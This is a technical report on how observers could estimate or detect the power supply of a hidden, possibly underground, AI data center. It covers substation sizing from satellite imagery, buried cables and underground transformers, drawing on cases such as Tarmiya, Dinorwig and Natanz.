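Where the transformers are hard to make out, an analyst might compare the size of the whole yard with that of one whose capacity is known. The Federation of American Scientists did this at Colossus, a data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of the site's substations. Another yard was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

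The utility's own figures are 142 MW for the first substation and 150 MW for the other. The agreement is close, but the test was easy because the same utility was supplying the same customer at both yards and had announced the second 150 MW in May 2025, five months before the image. The announced figures also describe how much power the customer would receive, not the transformers' rating, which could be higher.

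Gas-insulated switchgear makes a substation's area a less reliable guide to its capacity. Pressurized gas insulates better than air, so live parts that need meters of clearance in an open yard can sit much closer together inside sealed metal pipes. This shrinks the breakers and busbars but not the transformers. Suppose switchgear takes up four fifths of an open-air yard and gas insulation reduces that part to a tenth of its area. The whole substation then needs 28% of the original area, and an analyst who assumed air insulation would underestimate its capacity by a factor of 3.6.

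The compact switchgear is often inside a building, where the analyst can't count the bays and breakers either. But a building doesn't prove that the switchgear is gas-insulated. The Federation notes that indoor substations may contain air-cooled medium-voltage equipment, or transformers enclosed to reduce noise. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, owners may also put them indoors to control the temperature. Even in an open yard, a noise enclosure can hide the transformer tank. INGGERSON's *Maßbild Dämmhaus* (2018) is a drawing of a roofed enclosure for a 300 MVA transformer at Wilster in northern Germany. In these cases, the incoming line may give a better upper limit on the load than the yard does.

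### Signs that a substation serves one customer

A public substation has feeders that spread out toward homes and businesses, while one built for a single site sends nearly all its power in one direction. For a site inside a mountain, the clearest sign would be a cable trench or covered duct running from the transformers to the tunnel portal, with no lines running to a town. Two incoming circuits from different substations would suggest that the customer values a secure supply.

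CIA analysts used the same reasoning in the Urals. On the control board that Reeves studied, the three atomic sites stood out as large substations that no city needed. At one of them, the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the National Photographic Interpretation Center counted seven substations in 1961. Six served the plant, and the seventh supplied local industry at 35 kV. The analysts had to sort the substations by user before they could infer anything about the plant's load. Their table lists each substation's function and voltage but not its capacity in MVA.

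Railways are a common source of false alarms. Many of the substations in that table served electrified railways, often far from any town, and the 100 MVA Indian transformer described earlier is also for a railway. These substations normally stand beside the track, at intervals along the route.

A nearby substation may also belong to someone else, or the data center may be only one of its customers. Colossus drew 8 MW from an existing utility substation next door. Ignoring that substation would have made little difference to an estimate of the site's load, but attributing the full capacity of a large shared substation to one site could greatly overestimate it. The risk is smaller on a mountainside with few other customers, unless a mine or a hydroelectric station uses the same substation.

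### Empty bays and later stages

Utilities often prepare a substation for more equipment than they install at first. Overhead images may show a gantry with no conductors, busbars that run past the last breaker, or an empty concrete base between two firewalls. These features give a rough idea of the largest supply the builder planned for.

In a small-scale sizing example from the U.S. Army's engineering manual, the peak load starts at 15 MVA and grows by 3% of that figure each year for 25 years, to about 26 MVA. The designer installs two 7.5 MVA transformers and leaves space for a third. Fans can raise each unit to 10.5 MVA, so the first two can cover the peak for about 13 years, and the third would cover the rest. An observer would see spare space equal to half of what the two transformers occupy, which matches the planned growth fairly well. But most of the early growth comes from adding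 fans to the existing transformers, which an observer could easily miss.

The owner of a substation may fill its empty space next year or never, and a utility may have reserved that space for another customer. New foundations are stronger evidence than open ground, and a delivered transformer is stronger still because it costs millions of dollars and must be ordered long in advance. The Department of Energy put average delivery times in 2010 at 5 to 16 months, with some orders taking more than 20. The German 300 MVA unit weighs about 285 tonnes when shipped without its oil, so it needs special transport, which a well-timed image might show.

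An analyst who judges an unfinished substation by its layout can also overestimate how much power it can currently deliver. The Americans found a substation near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, that was designed for 400 or 500 kV but was only partly in service because some of its transformers and switching equipment had not arrived.

Repeated images reduce this problem. *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026), published by the satellite image seller Vantor, follows the construction of a data center south of Paris from 2022, including a new 225 kV substation for its two buildings. The Federation of American Scientists places the substation late in the visible construction of an ordinary data center, after the foundations, steel frame, roof and walls. If the data center is inside a mountain, most of those stages are hidden. The substation may then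 be one of the few parts of the project that an observer can track, and a new transformer can reveal an expansion when nothing else on the surface has changed.

### Finding substations and transformers with software

Free satellite images are good enough for finding whole substations. *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits* (2024) trained and tested programs to mark the area covered by substations in images of more than 27,000 places, most of which contained one. The European Sentinel-2 satellites took the images, usually four or five of each place. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a collection of tests for image-analysis programs, reuses the dataset and requires programs to mark each substation separately. The pixels are 10 meters across, and either of the American 300 MVA transformers would cover less than one, so a program can find the yard at this resolution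 but cannot count the equipment in it.

In *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping*, Bansal, Mody and colleagues (2025) tried to count substation components. They drew boxes by hand around the equipment in 1,389 images of American substations and trained 16 programs to find it. They scored each program from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed objects and false alarms, and counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. The best program scored 0.881 across all types of equipment. Transformers were the hardest type, averaging 0.347 across the 16 programs, because they are small and vary in appearance. That average includes some weak programs, so the best one must have done much better on transformers.

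The researchers then ran a faster but less accurate program, which had scored 0.623, on 11,085 images of substations across the country, at a resolution of about 0.6 meters. It found an average of 0.86 transformers per image and none in at least half of the images. Some of these sites are switchyards, and each image covered only a 150-meter square, but the program probably missed many transformers too. It also found about four times as many components per image in Florida's grid region as in the one that covers most of Texas. Differences between the regions' substations may explain part of that gap, and detection errors the rest. An analyst could use such a program to choose sites for closer study, but adding up its counts would give a poor estimate of capacity.

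None of these studies estimates a substation's capacity in MVA. Research on solar panels is further ahead. *Segmentation-Guided Direct Capacity Estimation of Rooftop Photovoltaics from Aerial Imagery* (Chen, Fan and Lin, 2026) used 7,590 French rooftop installations to train and test a program that predicts capacity from aerial images. Capacity is easier to estimate for solar panels because it is roughly proportional to their area, while transformers of the same rating can differ fourfold in the area they cover.

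A similar program for substations would need many images matched to the ratings on the transformers' nameplates. *A Reproducible Method for Mapping Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* (2024) notes that open datasets rarely describe how transformers are configured. Utilities have these records, and the parties to a treaty could agree to share them for declared sites. Inspectors would then have local examples for comparison, although a country could build a hidden site's substation differently from its declared ones.

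## Burying the supply line

A site can also be powered by an underground cable. An observer then has no towers or conductors to measure, and may not realize that a mountain has a large power supply. Cables cost more than overhead lines and lose heat less easily, but neither problem is serious for a 150 MW site a few kilometers from a substation.

### How much current a cable can carry

A high-voltage cable has a copper or aluminum conductor in the middle, insulation around it and a protective jacket. National Grid's *Dinorwig-Pentir Cables* (2019), a planning document from the company that owns the transmission network in England and Wales, describes the main types. Older cables use oil-soaked paper as insulation, while most new ones use cross-linked polyethylene, a plastic. With either type, the three conductors of a circuit can lie side by side.

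Heat from the conductor has to pass through the insulation and then through the soil. The plastic can withstand about 90 °C in continuous use, which limits the current. A simplified formula for the conductor's temperature is:

T = T₀ + I²R × (H₁ + H₂)

T₀ is the temperature of the undisturbed soil, and I²R is the heat each meter of conductor produces. H₁ is the thermal resistance of the cable's layers, and H₂ is that of the soil. Thermal resistance is the number of degrees each watt per meter adds to the temperature.

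If three touching cables are buried a meter deep and each carries 660 amperes through a copper conductor of 630 square millimeters, each produces about 17 watts of heat per meter. In moist soil at 15 °C, the conductors reach about 50 °C. In very dry soil, which conducts heat less than half as well, they reach almost 90 °C, leaving no spare capacity. By comparison, the overhead Drake conductor in the earlier example could shed about 100 watts per meter in a light wind. A buried cable therefore needs a thicker conductor for the same current, and engineers often pack special material around it to carry the heat away.

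The voltage determines how many cables a site needs. For 150 MVA, the power formula gives about 2,900 amperes at 30 kV, 660 at 132 kV and 220 at 400 kV.

| Voltage | Current for 150 MVA | Circuits needed at 800 A each | Charging power of one 10 km circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kV | 2,890 A | 4 | under 1 MVAr |
| 132 kV | 656 A | 1 | 11 MVAr |
| 400 kV | 217 A | 1 | 100 MVAr |

An operator who wants to keep running after a failure would add one more circuit in each row. The 30 kV supply would then have five circuits, or at least 15 separate conductors. Neighboring circuits heat each other, so engineers have to space them apart or run less current through each. A low-voltage supply therefore needs a wider trench than a high-voltage one.

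### Charging current and distance

The last column of the table comes from a second limit, which grows with distance. A cable behaves like a long capacitor. Its conductor and the grounded metal layer outside the insulation store electric charge, and this charge flows in and out as the voltage alternates. The resulting charging current carries only reactive power. The charging power is:

Q = 2πf × C × V² × L

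Here f is the grid frequency, C the capacitance per kilometer, V the voltage and L the cable length. At 50 hertz, with a typical capacitance of 0.2 microfarads per kilometer, a 10 km cable has a charging power of about 11 MVAr at 132 kV and about 100 MVAr at 400 kV. The charging currents are 48 and 145 amperes. These values would be a fifth higher on a 60-hertz grid.

Charging a 10 km cable takes up little of its capacity, even at 400 kV, where the charging current is two thirds of the current that a 150 MVA load needs. The two currents are a quarter of a cycle out of step, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and the total is less than their sum. If a 400 kV cable can carry 1,000 amperes, charging leaves about 989 amperes for useful power. At 132 kV it leaves about 999.

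A longer cable draws more charging current, which leaves less capacity for the load. If one end supplies all the charging current, it uses the cable's full 1,000-ampere capacity after about 70 km at 400 kV and about 210 km at 132 kV. Utilities can extend the range with shunt reactors.

Engineers often choose direct current for longer cables. The voltage stays constant, so the cable charges once and then needs no charging current. But each end needs a converter station, usually a large building with its own transformers. Direct current generally becomes worthwhile for cables longer than about 50–100 km, or between grids whose alternating voltages are not synchronized. There is little reason to use it for a site a few kilometers from a substation.

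### The buried 400 kV link at Dinorwig

The Dinorwig hydropower station in north Wales has used buried cables to carry more than ten times this power for over forty years. It lies inside the mountain Elidir Fawr and can generate up to 1,728 MW, according to The Engineer's *Dinorwig pumped hydro station gets cable upgrade*. As a pumped-storage station, it also draws power from the grid to pump water uphill. *Dinorwig-Pentir* (2022), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes the station as the largest single demand on the system while it pumps. So a very large load can run inside a mountain with no overhead line at the entrance.

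Two 400 kV cable circuits, installed in 1980, connect the station's underground substation to another substation at Pentir, about 12 km away. Each carries about 1,250 amperes at the station's full output. The route follows the edge of Snowdonia National Park, which probably explains why the builders chose cables. National Grid says the main advantage of cables over pylons is their smaller visual impact.

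To remove the heat, the builders laid water pipes between the cables and surrounded everything with a mixture of sand and cement. The cables lose some capacity if the cooling system leaks or a valve fails. Finding and repairing a fault is also slow, because workers need special equipment to break open the hard mixture.

Joints have caused some of the worst trouble. Workers build a long cable on site by joining shorter sections, since trucks can carry only so much cable on one drum. Dinorwig's output rises and falls often, so the cables repeatedly heat up and cool down. This makes the metal expand and contract, which strains the joints. Joints failed in 2002, 2012 and 2013, and the 2013 failure caused an outage of several weeks.

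Ofgem reports that one circuit was out of service for 989 days in the ten years to December 2019, and the other for 759. The two circuits share a trench for much of the route, so repairs to one require switching off both. An operator whose circuits share a trench or a pylon may therefore want a second route, which gives an observer another chance to find the supply.

Dinorwig is a harsh test, though, because its cables are an old oil-filled type and its load strains the joints more than a data center's steadier load would. Its record is good evidence that high-voltage cables can supply a mountain site for decades, but it is a poor guide to how often a modern cable would fail.

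National Grid put the cost of replacing the cables and the substation at £184 million. The new link will have three circuits with plastic insulation. National Grid switched on the first in January 2025, and Energy Global's *National Grid energises second new Dinorwig-Pentir circuit* reports that it has since switched on the second.

The IET, a British engineering institution, estimates that a buried cable costs about 4.5 times as much over its lifetime as an overhead line of the same capacity. Its figures for 400 kV are about £1,190 per megawatt of capacity per kilometer for an overhead line and £5,300 for a buried cable. At those rates, 12 km of line with Dinorwig's capacity would cost about £25 million overhead and £110 million underground. A 150 MW link would cost more per megawatt, because digging a trench costs much the same whatever the cable carries. Even so, the extra expense would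 be small compared with the billions of dollars that the computers in a large AI data center cost, so price is a weak reason to rule out a buried supply.

### The hidden supply at Tarmiya

The best-known case of a buried line at a secret plant comes from Iraq. Between 1986 and 1990, a Yugoslav state company built a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 km north of Baghdad. The plant was to use electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter ions needed for bombs separate from the heavier ones. The United States had used this process in the 1940s, but it takes so much electricity and labor that few foreign experts expected anyone to use it again.

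*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (U.S. Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) reports that Tarmiya had no security fence and "no visible electrical capacity". Inspectors discovered only later that a 30 kV underground cable supplied it from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. A later Federation of American Scientists page repeats this passage almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence.

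The claim appears to go back to David Kay, who led three inspection teams in Iraq for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Office of Technology Assessment credits discussions with Kay and a talk he gave in May 1992. The buried line appeared in print that July in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, an article by Kay and Jay Davis, who had served on two of the teams. The first official account, the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), doesn't mention the cable and covers only the power supply inside the plant.

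The accounts also disagree about the substation. Like the later report, Davis and Kay describe a 30 kV underground line from "a major substation several kilometers away", but they also mention a 175 MW substation on the site. There may well have been two, since a plant with so many buildings would need somewhere on site to divide up the incoming power. Equipment for 30 kV can fit inside an ordinary building, which would explain why nobody recognized it from above. But if the 175 MW substation stood in the open, "no visible electrical capacity" is an exaggeration.

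The size of the supply is better established. The IAEA found more than 100 MW of capacity at Building 33, the main hall, and about 40 MW at the smaller Building 245. Davis and Kay count 132 transformers of 1 MW each beside the main hall and another 25 of 1–2 MW beside a smaller one. The transformers total 157–182 MW, in line with either figure for the substation. At 30 kV, carrying 150–175 MW takes about 2,900 to 3,400 amperes, so the "line" must have been several parallel circuits if it was meant to run the whole plant.

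#### What observers missed

Foreign analysts knew about Tarmiya but misjudged its purpose, listing it during the 1991 Gulf War as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Centrifuges enrich uranium with far less electricity than electromagnetic separation, so the lack of a visible power line would have been consistent with a centrifuge plant. Seeing the line might not have corrected the mistake, however. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, and analysts won't look for the power supply of a process they have ruled out.

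The plant also lacked the air defenses and multiple fences that analysts might expect at a nuclear site, because the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone. Only eight of the 70 separators planned for the main hall were running when the war began. Based on their share of the capacity of the transformers beside the hall, they would have needed about 15 MW. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that heat released into the air or the Tigris, which a buried cable would not have hidden, might well have been observable once the plant was in operation.

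The builders knew about the power supply but not its purpose. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement* reports that Iraq told the Yugoslav company the workshops would hold heavy machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. A subcontractor installed the electrical equipment, and the German company Siemens was one of the main suppliers. A foreign government with access to these companies' records could have learned of the large supply years before the war, although it might have believed the cover story.

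#### What exposed the plant

Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it in later raids, still without knowing what it was.

UN inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991. Iraq told them that Building 33 was a transformer factory, but the inspectors found no sign of the metalworking and coil-winding equipment such a factory needs. During the same visit, a defector who claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project fled Iraq. In late June, inspectors at a military compound near Fallujah photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying parts of the separators, mostly from Tarmiya. Iraq then declared its enrichment programs. The Office of Technology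 Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) adds that analyses of dust and other samples helped disprove Iraq's cover stories.

The electrical supply was some of the strongest evidence on the ground. The IAEA team said it identified the process from the unusual power and cooling equipment in Buildings 33 and 245. It used the same reasoning at Iraq's declared nuclear research center, where one physics building had a 7.4 MW supply, far more than its stated use required. Burying the cable at Tarmiya had hidden the supply from a distance, but someone inside the plant would still have had reason to ask why a transformer factory needed more than 100 MW.

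None of these accounts describes anyone tracing the unexplained power from the distant substation before the war. That was perhaps the best chance to find the plant through its electricity use, but Iraq had plenty of idle generating capacity, so the plant's demand would not have caused a noticeable shortage.

### What a buried line leaves visible

A buried cable is easiest to find while workers are laying it. They have to strip the topsoil, dig the trench, bring in special fill and build a track for heavy vehicles. For a large high-voltage link, this can disturb a strip tens of meters wide, much wider than the finished trench. The work takes weeks or months, so a satellite that passes every few days has many chances to photograph it.

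Wherever two sections of cable meet, workers dig a wider pit, known as a joint bay, and keep it dry and clean while they connect them. The Engineer describes the new Dinorwig circuit as three 12.2 km cables, each made from 14 sections, so the joints are about 870 meters apart. The circuit weighs about 1,500 tonnes, or roughly 36 tonnes per section. An observer might therefore see 42 heavy cable drums arrive and a row of evenly spaced pits along the route. A water or gas pipeline leaves a similar trench, but its builders weld together much shorter pieces and don't need these widely spaced pits.

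When the work ends, crews usually cover the joint bays with soil, although small covers or cabinets may remain for testing the cable. Part of the Dinorwig route runs beneath two main roads, where the visible trace is a strip of new asphalt that looks like any other utility repair.

#### How long the trench remains visible

How long a trench scar stays visible depends mostly on the ground. In plowed farmland, it often fades from ordinary images within one or two growing seasons. Crops over the trench can still differ in color during dry summers long afterward, because the refilled soil holds water differently. In desert or thin mountain soil, where plants grow slowly, a scar can last for decades. Tracks from tank exercises in the 1940s were still visible in California's Mojave Desert half a century later. In forest, the owner normally keeps trees off the route so that roots don't damage the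 cable or dry out the soil. The cleared strip lasts as long as the cable, but it is usually narrower than the clearing for an overhead line and could pass for a track or a firebreak.

Analysts can also detect digging by comparing satellite radar signals from the same ground before and after the work, looking for places where the fine structure of the surface has changed. In a desert, the surroundings can stay almost the same for months, so a new trench stands out even after workers have smoothed it over. In farmland, growing plants change the signal everywhere within weeks, which hides the trench. If both images were taken after the digging ended, they show little except perhaps the slow settling of the fill. Radar is therefore most useful when an archive holds images from just before and just after construction, which an analyst can compare even years later.

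A cable in use also warms the ground. The three cables in the earlier example together release about 50 watts per meter, or about 16 watts per square meter of ground directly above them. On a calm night, that might warm the surface by one or two degrees in a stripe a couple of meters wide. A thermal camera on an aircraft might detect the stripe, but thermal satellites with 100-meter pixels would average it away. Instruments can also measure the magnetic field above the cable, but only from close by.

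#### The other end of the cable

Sometimes only the last part of a line is underground. The overhead section then stops at a dead-end tower, where the conductors connect to the cables through tall insulators called sealing ends. At 400 kV these usually stand in a fenced compound, while at 132 kV they may sit on the tower itself. A line that stops at such a tower, with no substation beside it, almost certainly continues underground. The direction of the line is only a weak clue to the cable's route, because the cable can turn sharply a few meters from the tower.

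If the whole link is underground, it starts inside a substation. The bay for the cable has a breaker and sealing ends but no overhead line leaving it, which a sharp image can show if the switchgear is outdoors. At 400 kV, a large shunt reactor is another possible sign. A cable as long as Dinorwig's produces about 120 MVAr of reactive power per circuit, and the plan for three circuits includes an extra reactor to absorb some of it. At 132 kV, the same length produces only about 13 MVAr, which a utility can often manage without a reactor.

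The observer can also compare the substation with its surroundings, as the CIA analysts did in the Urals. An average load of 150 MW is roughly what a European city of 200,000 people uses, including its industry. If a substation of that size has only villages around it and no lines leading elsewhere, it probably supplies a large user that the observer has not identified. But utilities also build ahead of demand, and a substation near a real city could supply another 150 MW without looking unusual.

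An observer who finds a suspicious substation still doesn't know which mountain it serves. If the cable could be up to 5 km long, the site lies within an area of about 80 square kilometers. If it could be up to 20 km, still an easy distance for a 132 kV cable, the area is about 1,260 square kilometers, and the observer needs to find the trench, a tunnel entrance or some other evidence to narrow it down.

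## Moving transformers and switchgear underground or indoors

A supply cable has to end at transformers, and an analyst who can see them can estimate a site's capacity without finding the cable. Engineers can hide the transformers too. Utilities have built large substations under city streets and inside mountains for decades, usually because land was scarce or the generators were already underground. At such a site, an observer cannot see how many transformers there are or how large they are, and so cannot use the substation to estimate firm capacity.

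### Substations under cities

Shanghai's Jing'an substation fills a cylinder 130 meters across and 33.5 meters deep, according to T&D World's *East China Electric Power Uses 3D Engineering Software to Design Underground Substation* (2010). Three groups of transformers, rated at 1,500 MVA each, step the power down from 500 kV. Their total capacity of 4,500 MVA is fifteen times that of the substation in the earlier 150 MW example. The cylinder encloses about 445,000 cubic meters, but the ground floor covers only 1,590 square meters, about an eighth of the cylinder's footprint. The project cost 1.47 billion yuan, or $215 million at the time.

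Singapore's 230 kV substation at Labrador sits beneath a 34-story office tower. T&D World's *Singapore Goes Underground with 230-kV Substation* (2021) describes four basement levels measuring about 150 meters long, 100 meters wide and 24 meters deep in total. Planners first discussed the substation in 2014, and work began in early 2019. *Beneath the City* (2025), by Singapore's energy regulator, EMA, treats it as finished by January 2025. By comparison, a Chinese utility built an above-ground 500 kV substation from prefabricated modules in 14 months (Li, *Nation's 1st modular 500-kV substation online*, 2025). The pandemic slowed the Singapore project, as did its site, 50 meters from train tunnels and 350 meters from the sea. The work was also conspicuous, with trucks delivering concrete for the base every minute during two two-day sessions.

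Most of central Tokyo's highest-voltage substations are in building basements, according to T&D World's *Increasing Capacity to Central Tokyo*, and some of their transformers are rated at 300 MVA. The city's utility, TEPCO, says outdoor substations generally cost less but need so much land that most are in the suburbs.

A substation can also stand at street level inside an ordinary-looking building. Toronto's utility built many small ones that look like houses, although each supplies only a neighborhood. Indoor substations at higher voltages usually occupy plain halls, like the rectangular buildings that Epoch AI describes in China. From above, such a hall could look like a warehouse if its power lines are underground.

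### Transformers inside mountains

An underground hydropower station is the closest parallel to a data center in a mountain. Its transformers raise the voltage instead of lowering it, but the equipment is much the same.

Nant de Drance is a 900 MW pumped-storage station in the Swiss Alps. Its transformer cavern is 132 meters long, 18 wide and 18 high, according to *900 MW Nant de Drance Pumped Storage Power Plant, Switzerland* by AFRY, an engineering firm that worked on the station. Hitachi Energy supplied six transformers of 175 MVA each, or 1,050 MVA in total. Swissgrid's *The Nant de Drance power plant is definitively connected* (2022) places the 380 kV switchgear inside the mountain as well.

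Australia's Snowy 2.0, a 2,200 MW power station under construction about 800 meters underground, will have a transformer hall 223 meters long and 46 meters high, according to ESD News' *Excavation breakthrough for Snowy 2.0 transformer hall*. Crews began digging the station's two main caverns in June 2023. More than three years later, Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 cost reassessment complete* (2026) reported that excavation of the caverns was 90% complete.

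| Site | Highest voltage | Capacity | Underground space | Cost | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing'an, Shanghai | 500 kV | 4,500 MVA | 445,000 m³ | 1.47 billion yuan | Finished by 2010 |
| Labrador, Singapore | 230 kV | – | Up to 360,000 m³ | – | 2019 to about 2024 |
| Nant de Drance | 380 kV | 1,050 MVA | 43,000 m³ (transformer cavern) | 2.2 billion Swiss francs (whole plant) | 2008–2022 (whole plant) |
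| Snowy 2.0 | 330 kV | 2,200 MW | Transformer hall 223 m long, 46 m high | 22.2 billion Australian dollars (whole plant, target) | Due in late 2029 |

The Shanghai cylinder takes up about 99 cubic meters per MVA, and the Swiss transformer cavern about 41. At those rates, 300 MVA of transformers for a 150 MW data center would need 12,000 to 30,000 cubic meters, or a hall 18 meters wide, 18 meters high and roughly 40 to 90 meters long. The actual volume could be higher, because corridors, cranes and safety clearances don't shrink in proportion to the load. But Lefdal's 75 halls average 1,600 square meters of floor, so the substation would fit into about one of them.

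Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Shanghai paid about $48,000 per MVA, or $14 million for 300 MVA in 2010 prices. A 500 kV substation planned for Beijing's Fengtai district costs over six times as much per MVA. Sxcoal's *Fengtai 500kV substation project gets Beijing approval* gives 4.97 billion yuan for 2,400 MVA, in a project that also includes an 8.7 km cable tunnel. Even at that rate, 300 MVA would cost about $90 million, which is small compared with the price of the computers.

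### Getting a transformer through a tunnel

*Kidston Pumped Storage Hydro Project* (Crowley, 2023) describes how the builders of a 250 MW station in northern Queensland planned to move two 275 kV transformers into its cavern. Each transformer serves a 125 MW generator, weighs 120 tonnes and is about 9 meters long, 3.2 wide and 4 high. The access tunnel is 6 meters wide and 6 high, with curves of 60 meters' radius. Each transformer would travel on a low deck between two sets of self-propelled trailers. The cavern has no room for a truck to turn, so an overhead crane would lift the empty trailer and swing it around.

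Many mines have tunnels of about that size. An observer therefore can't conclude from a modest portal that the transformers must be outside.

For much larger transformers, the first limits are roads and railways. Transformers for Switzerland's Bieudron hydropower station could weigh no more than 280 tonnes and had to fit through railway tunnels, according to Water Power Magazine. One way around such limits is to use single-phase tanks. Conventional 300 MVA units for underground substations consist of three of these tanks, according to *Realization of the Compact Outdoor Substation by Advanced Gas-insulated Transformers*, by Kagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues. But the separate tanks need at least twice as much space, and Bieudron's owners chose three-phase units partly because they were cheaper. A data center can avoid the problem by sharing its load among several smaller transformers, as Lefdal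 does with its 30 MW modules.

The route has to stay open after construction because a transformer may fail and need replacing. In late 2025, one of the three transformers failed at the Waratah Super Battery, a large grid battery in Australia. The battery kept running at 350 MW instead of its planned 850 MW, with a second transformer switched off as a precaution. Energy-Storage.news' *Waratah Super Battery transformer replacement scheduled for Q3 2026 delivery in Australia* reported that the new unit was due most of a year after the failure. An operator with a spare inside the mountain could avoid that wait, and an observer would then see no delivery when a transformer failed.

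### Fire, pressure and heat

A large transformer can hold tens of tonnes of oil, and smoke from a fire in a tunnel has few ways out. In August 2020, a fire at the Srisailam hydropower station in southern India killed nine of the 17 people inside. Power Magazine's *Nine Dead in Hydropower Plant Blaze in India* reports that the fire started in the control panels and that, by preliminary accounts, an auxiliary transformer exploded as it spread. When operators cut the power, the ventilation stopped and the emergency exit would not open, which left the main tunnel as the only way out. The case mainly illustrates the danger of smoke and a single exit, since burning transformer oil does not seem to have started the fire. Snowy 2.0 has two main tunnels, one for access and the other for emergencies, cables and ventilation, according to *Ventilation challenges and opportunities at tunnelling construction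 operation*.

An electrical fault can also burst a transformer. An arc inside the tank turns some of the oil into gas within thousandths of a second, and oil hardly compresses, so the pressure rises very fast. If the steel splits in a closed chamber, the blast and burning oil need a way out, so engineers put each transformer in its own strong room, with a path for the pressure to escape away from the corridors people use.

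Since 1989, Tokyo's utility has avoided oil by installing large transformers filled with sulfur hexafluoride, the pressurized gas that also insulates compact switchgear. The gas doesn't burn, and because it compresses, a fault raises the pressure more slowly than it would in oil. These transformers also need no oil reservoir on top, so the ceilings can be 2 to 2.5 meters lower. The gas is hazardous in a cavern because it is heavier than air and can collect in low places and displace the oxygen.

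The Tokyo units had run for a combined 172 years without a major failure when the utility's engineer described them in T&D World. That record is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.7% a year, and ordinary large transformers often have a lower rate.

Heat is a smaller problem than it might appear. A large transformer loses roughly 0.3 to 0.5% of its power at full load. Part of that loss occurs in the core and is constant, and the rest occurs in the windings and grows with the square of the load:

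Loss = P₀ + P₁ × (S / S₁)²

P₀ is the core loss, P₁ the winding loss at full load, S the load in MVA and S₁ the transformer's rating. Suppose a 100 MVA transformer loses 0.05 MW in its core and 0.35 MW in its windings at full load. When three of these share a 150 MW load, each runs at 53% of its rating and loses about 0.15 MW. Together they give off 0.44 MW of heat.

Nearly all of the 150 MW that the site draws ends up as heat, so the transformers account for about 0.3% of the heat the cooling system must remove. The uninterruptible power supplies, with losses of 2–4%, can give off several times as much. An observer who measured the site's total heat could not tell whether the transformers were inside or outside. Each transformer chamber still needs its own cooling, since its 0.15 MW of heat is the output of about a hundred household heaters. In Singapore the builders installed a water-cooling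 system for this, and a data center in a mountain would normally have one already.

### Why a hardened site would bury this equipment

Lefdal's operator wanted to protect its transformers from intruders and drones. A government that feared an air strike would have a stronger reason to protect its own, because surface equipment can be the weak point of an underground site.

Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, had more than 18,400 centrifuges in an underground hall (Albright and Faragasso, 2025, *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*). Much of their power equipment was above ground. On June 13, 2025, Israeli strikes destroyed a substation, the main power supply building, the emergency supply and the backup generators, according to Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programs. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that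 the main underground plant did not appear to have been hit, but that the loss of power could have damaged it (Fortune, 2025).

The power cut can't account for all the damage. Images from the next day showed two or three small craters above the halls, which Albright and Faragasso link to ground-penetrating weapons. American bunker-buster bombs struck the site on June 22. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, reports that the primary power equipment and generators were still in ruins five months after the war. Iran had little reason to restore power to wrecked halls, so this doesn't show how long repairs would take.

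Power cuts are also more likely to damage centrifuges than computer chips, because centrifuge rotors spin so fast that they can break if they slow down without control. An attack on a data center's substation would stop the computing until the owner found new transformers, but it would probably leave the chips intact.

Moving equipment underground doesn't protect it from sabotage. In April 2021, an explosion at Natanz cut power to the underground centrifuges. Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said in an interview translated by MEMRI that the system had been designed to withstand air strikes. The explosion damaged the distribution equipment and the cable from the backup batteries. The Jerusalem Post's *Natanz attack hit 50 meters underground, destroyed most of the facility* describes the target as a substation deep underground. Abbasi was less clear, describing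 a hub at the site from which electricity goes 40–50 meters down, so some of the damaged equipment may have been nearer the surface.

#### How little power a centrifuge plant needs

Fordow, Iran's other large enrichment plant, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It is a weak precedent for a hidden data center because it needs far less electricity. Asia Times gives its design capacity as 2,976 centrifuges, against about 50,000 at Natanz. Even if each centrifuge and its share of the pumps and cooling drew a kilowatt, a generous allowance, Fordow would need only about 3 MW. A single 13.8 kV circuit could supply that with about 130 amperes. A 150 MW data center needs fifty times as much power, so its demand is much closer to that of Tarmiya's electromagnetic plant.

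At Natanz, analysts could identify the electrical equipment in satellite images and track its condition after the strikes. Their published accounts of Fordow focus on the tunnel entrances and ventilation. A supply of a few megawatts would be easy to overlook, so Fordow is weak evidence of whether a country could hide the power supply for a large data center.

### Traces of a buried substation

#### Deliveries

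The transformers have to be transported to the site. In May 2026, a 125-tonne unit arrived at a substation in southeastern Australia after travelling 8,000 km by sea from South Korea and 480 km by road, according to Transgrid's *Monthly construction update May 2026* (2026). One truck pulled the 14-axle trailer and two pushed it, and schoolchildren came out to watch. According to pv magazine Australia, a 500 MW battery north of Sydney needed two 254-tonne transformers.

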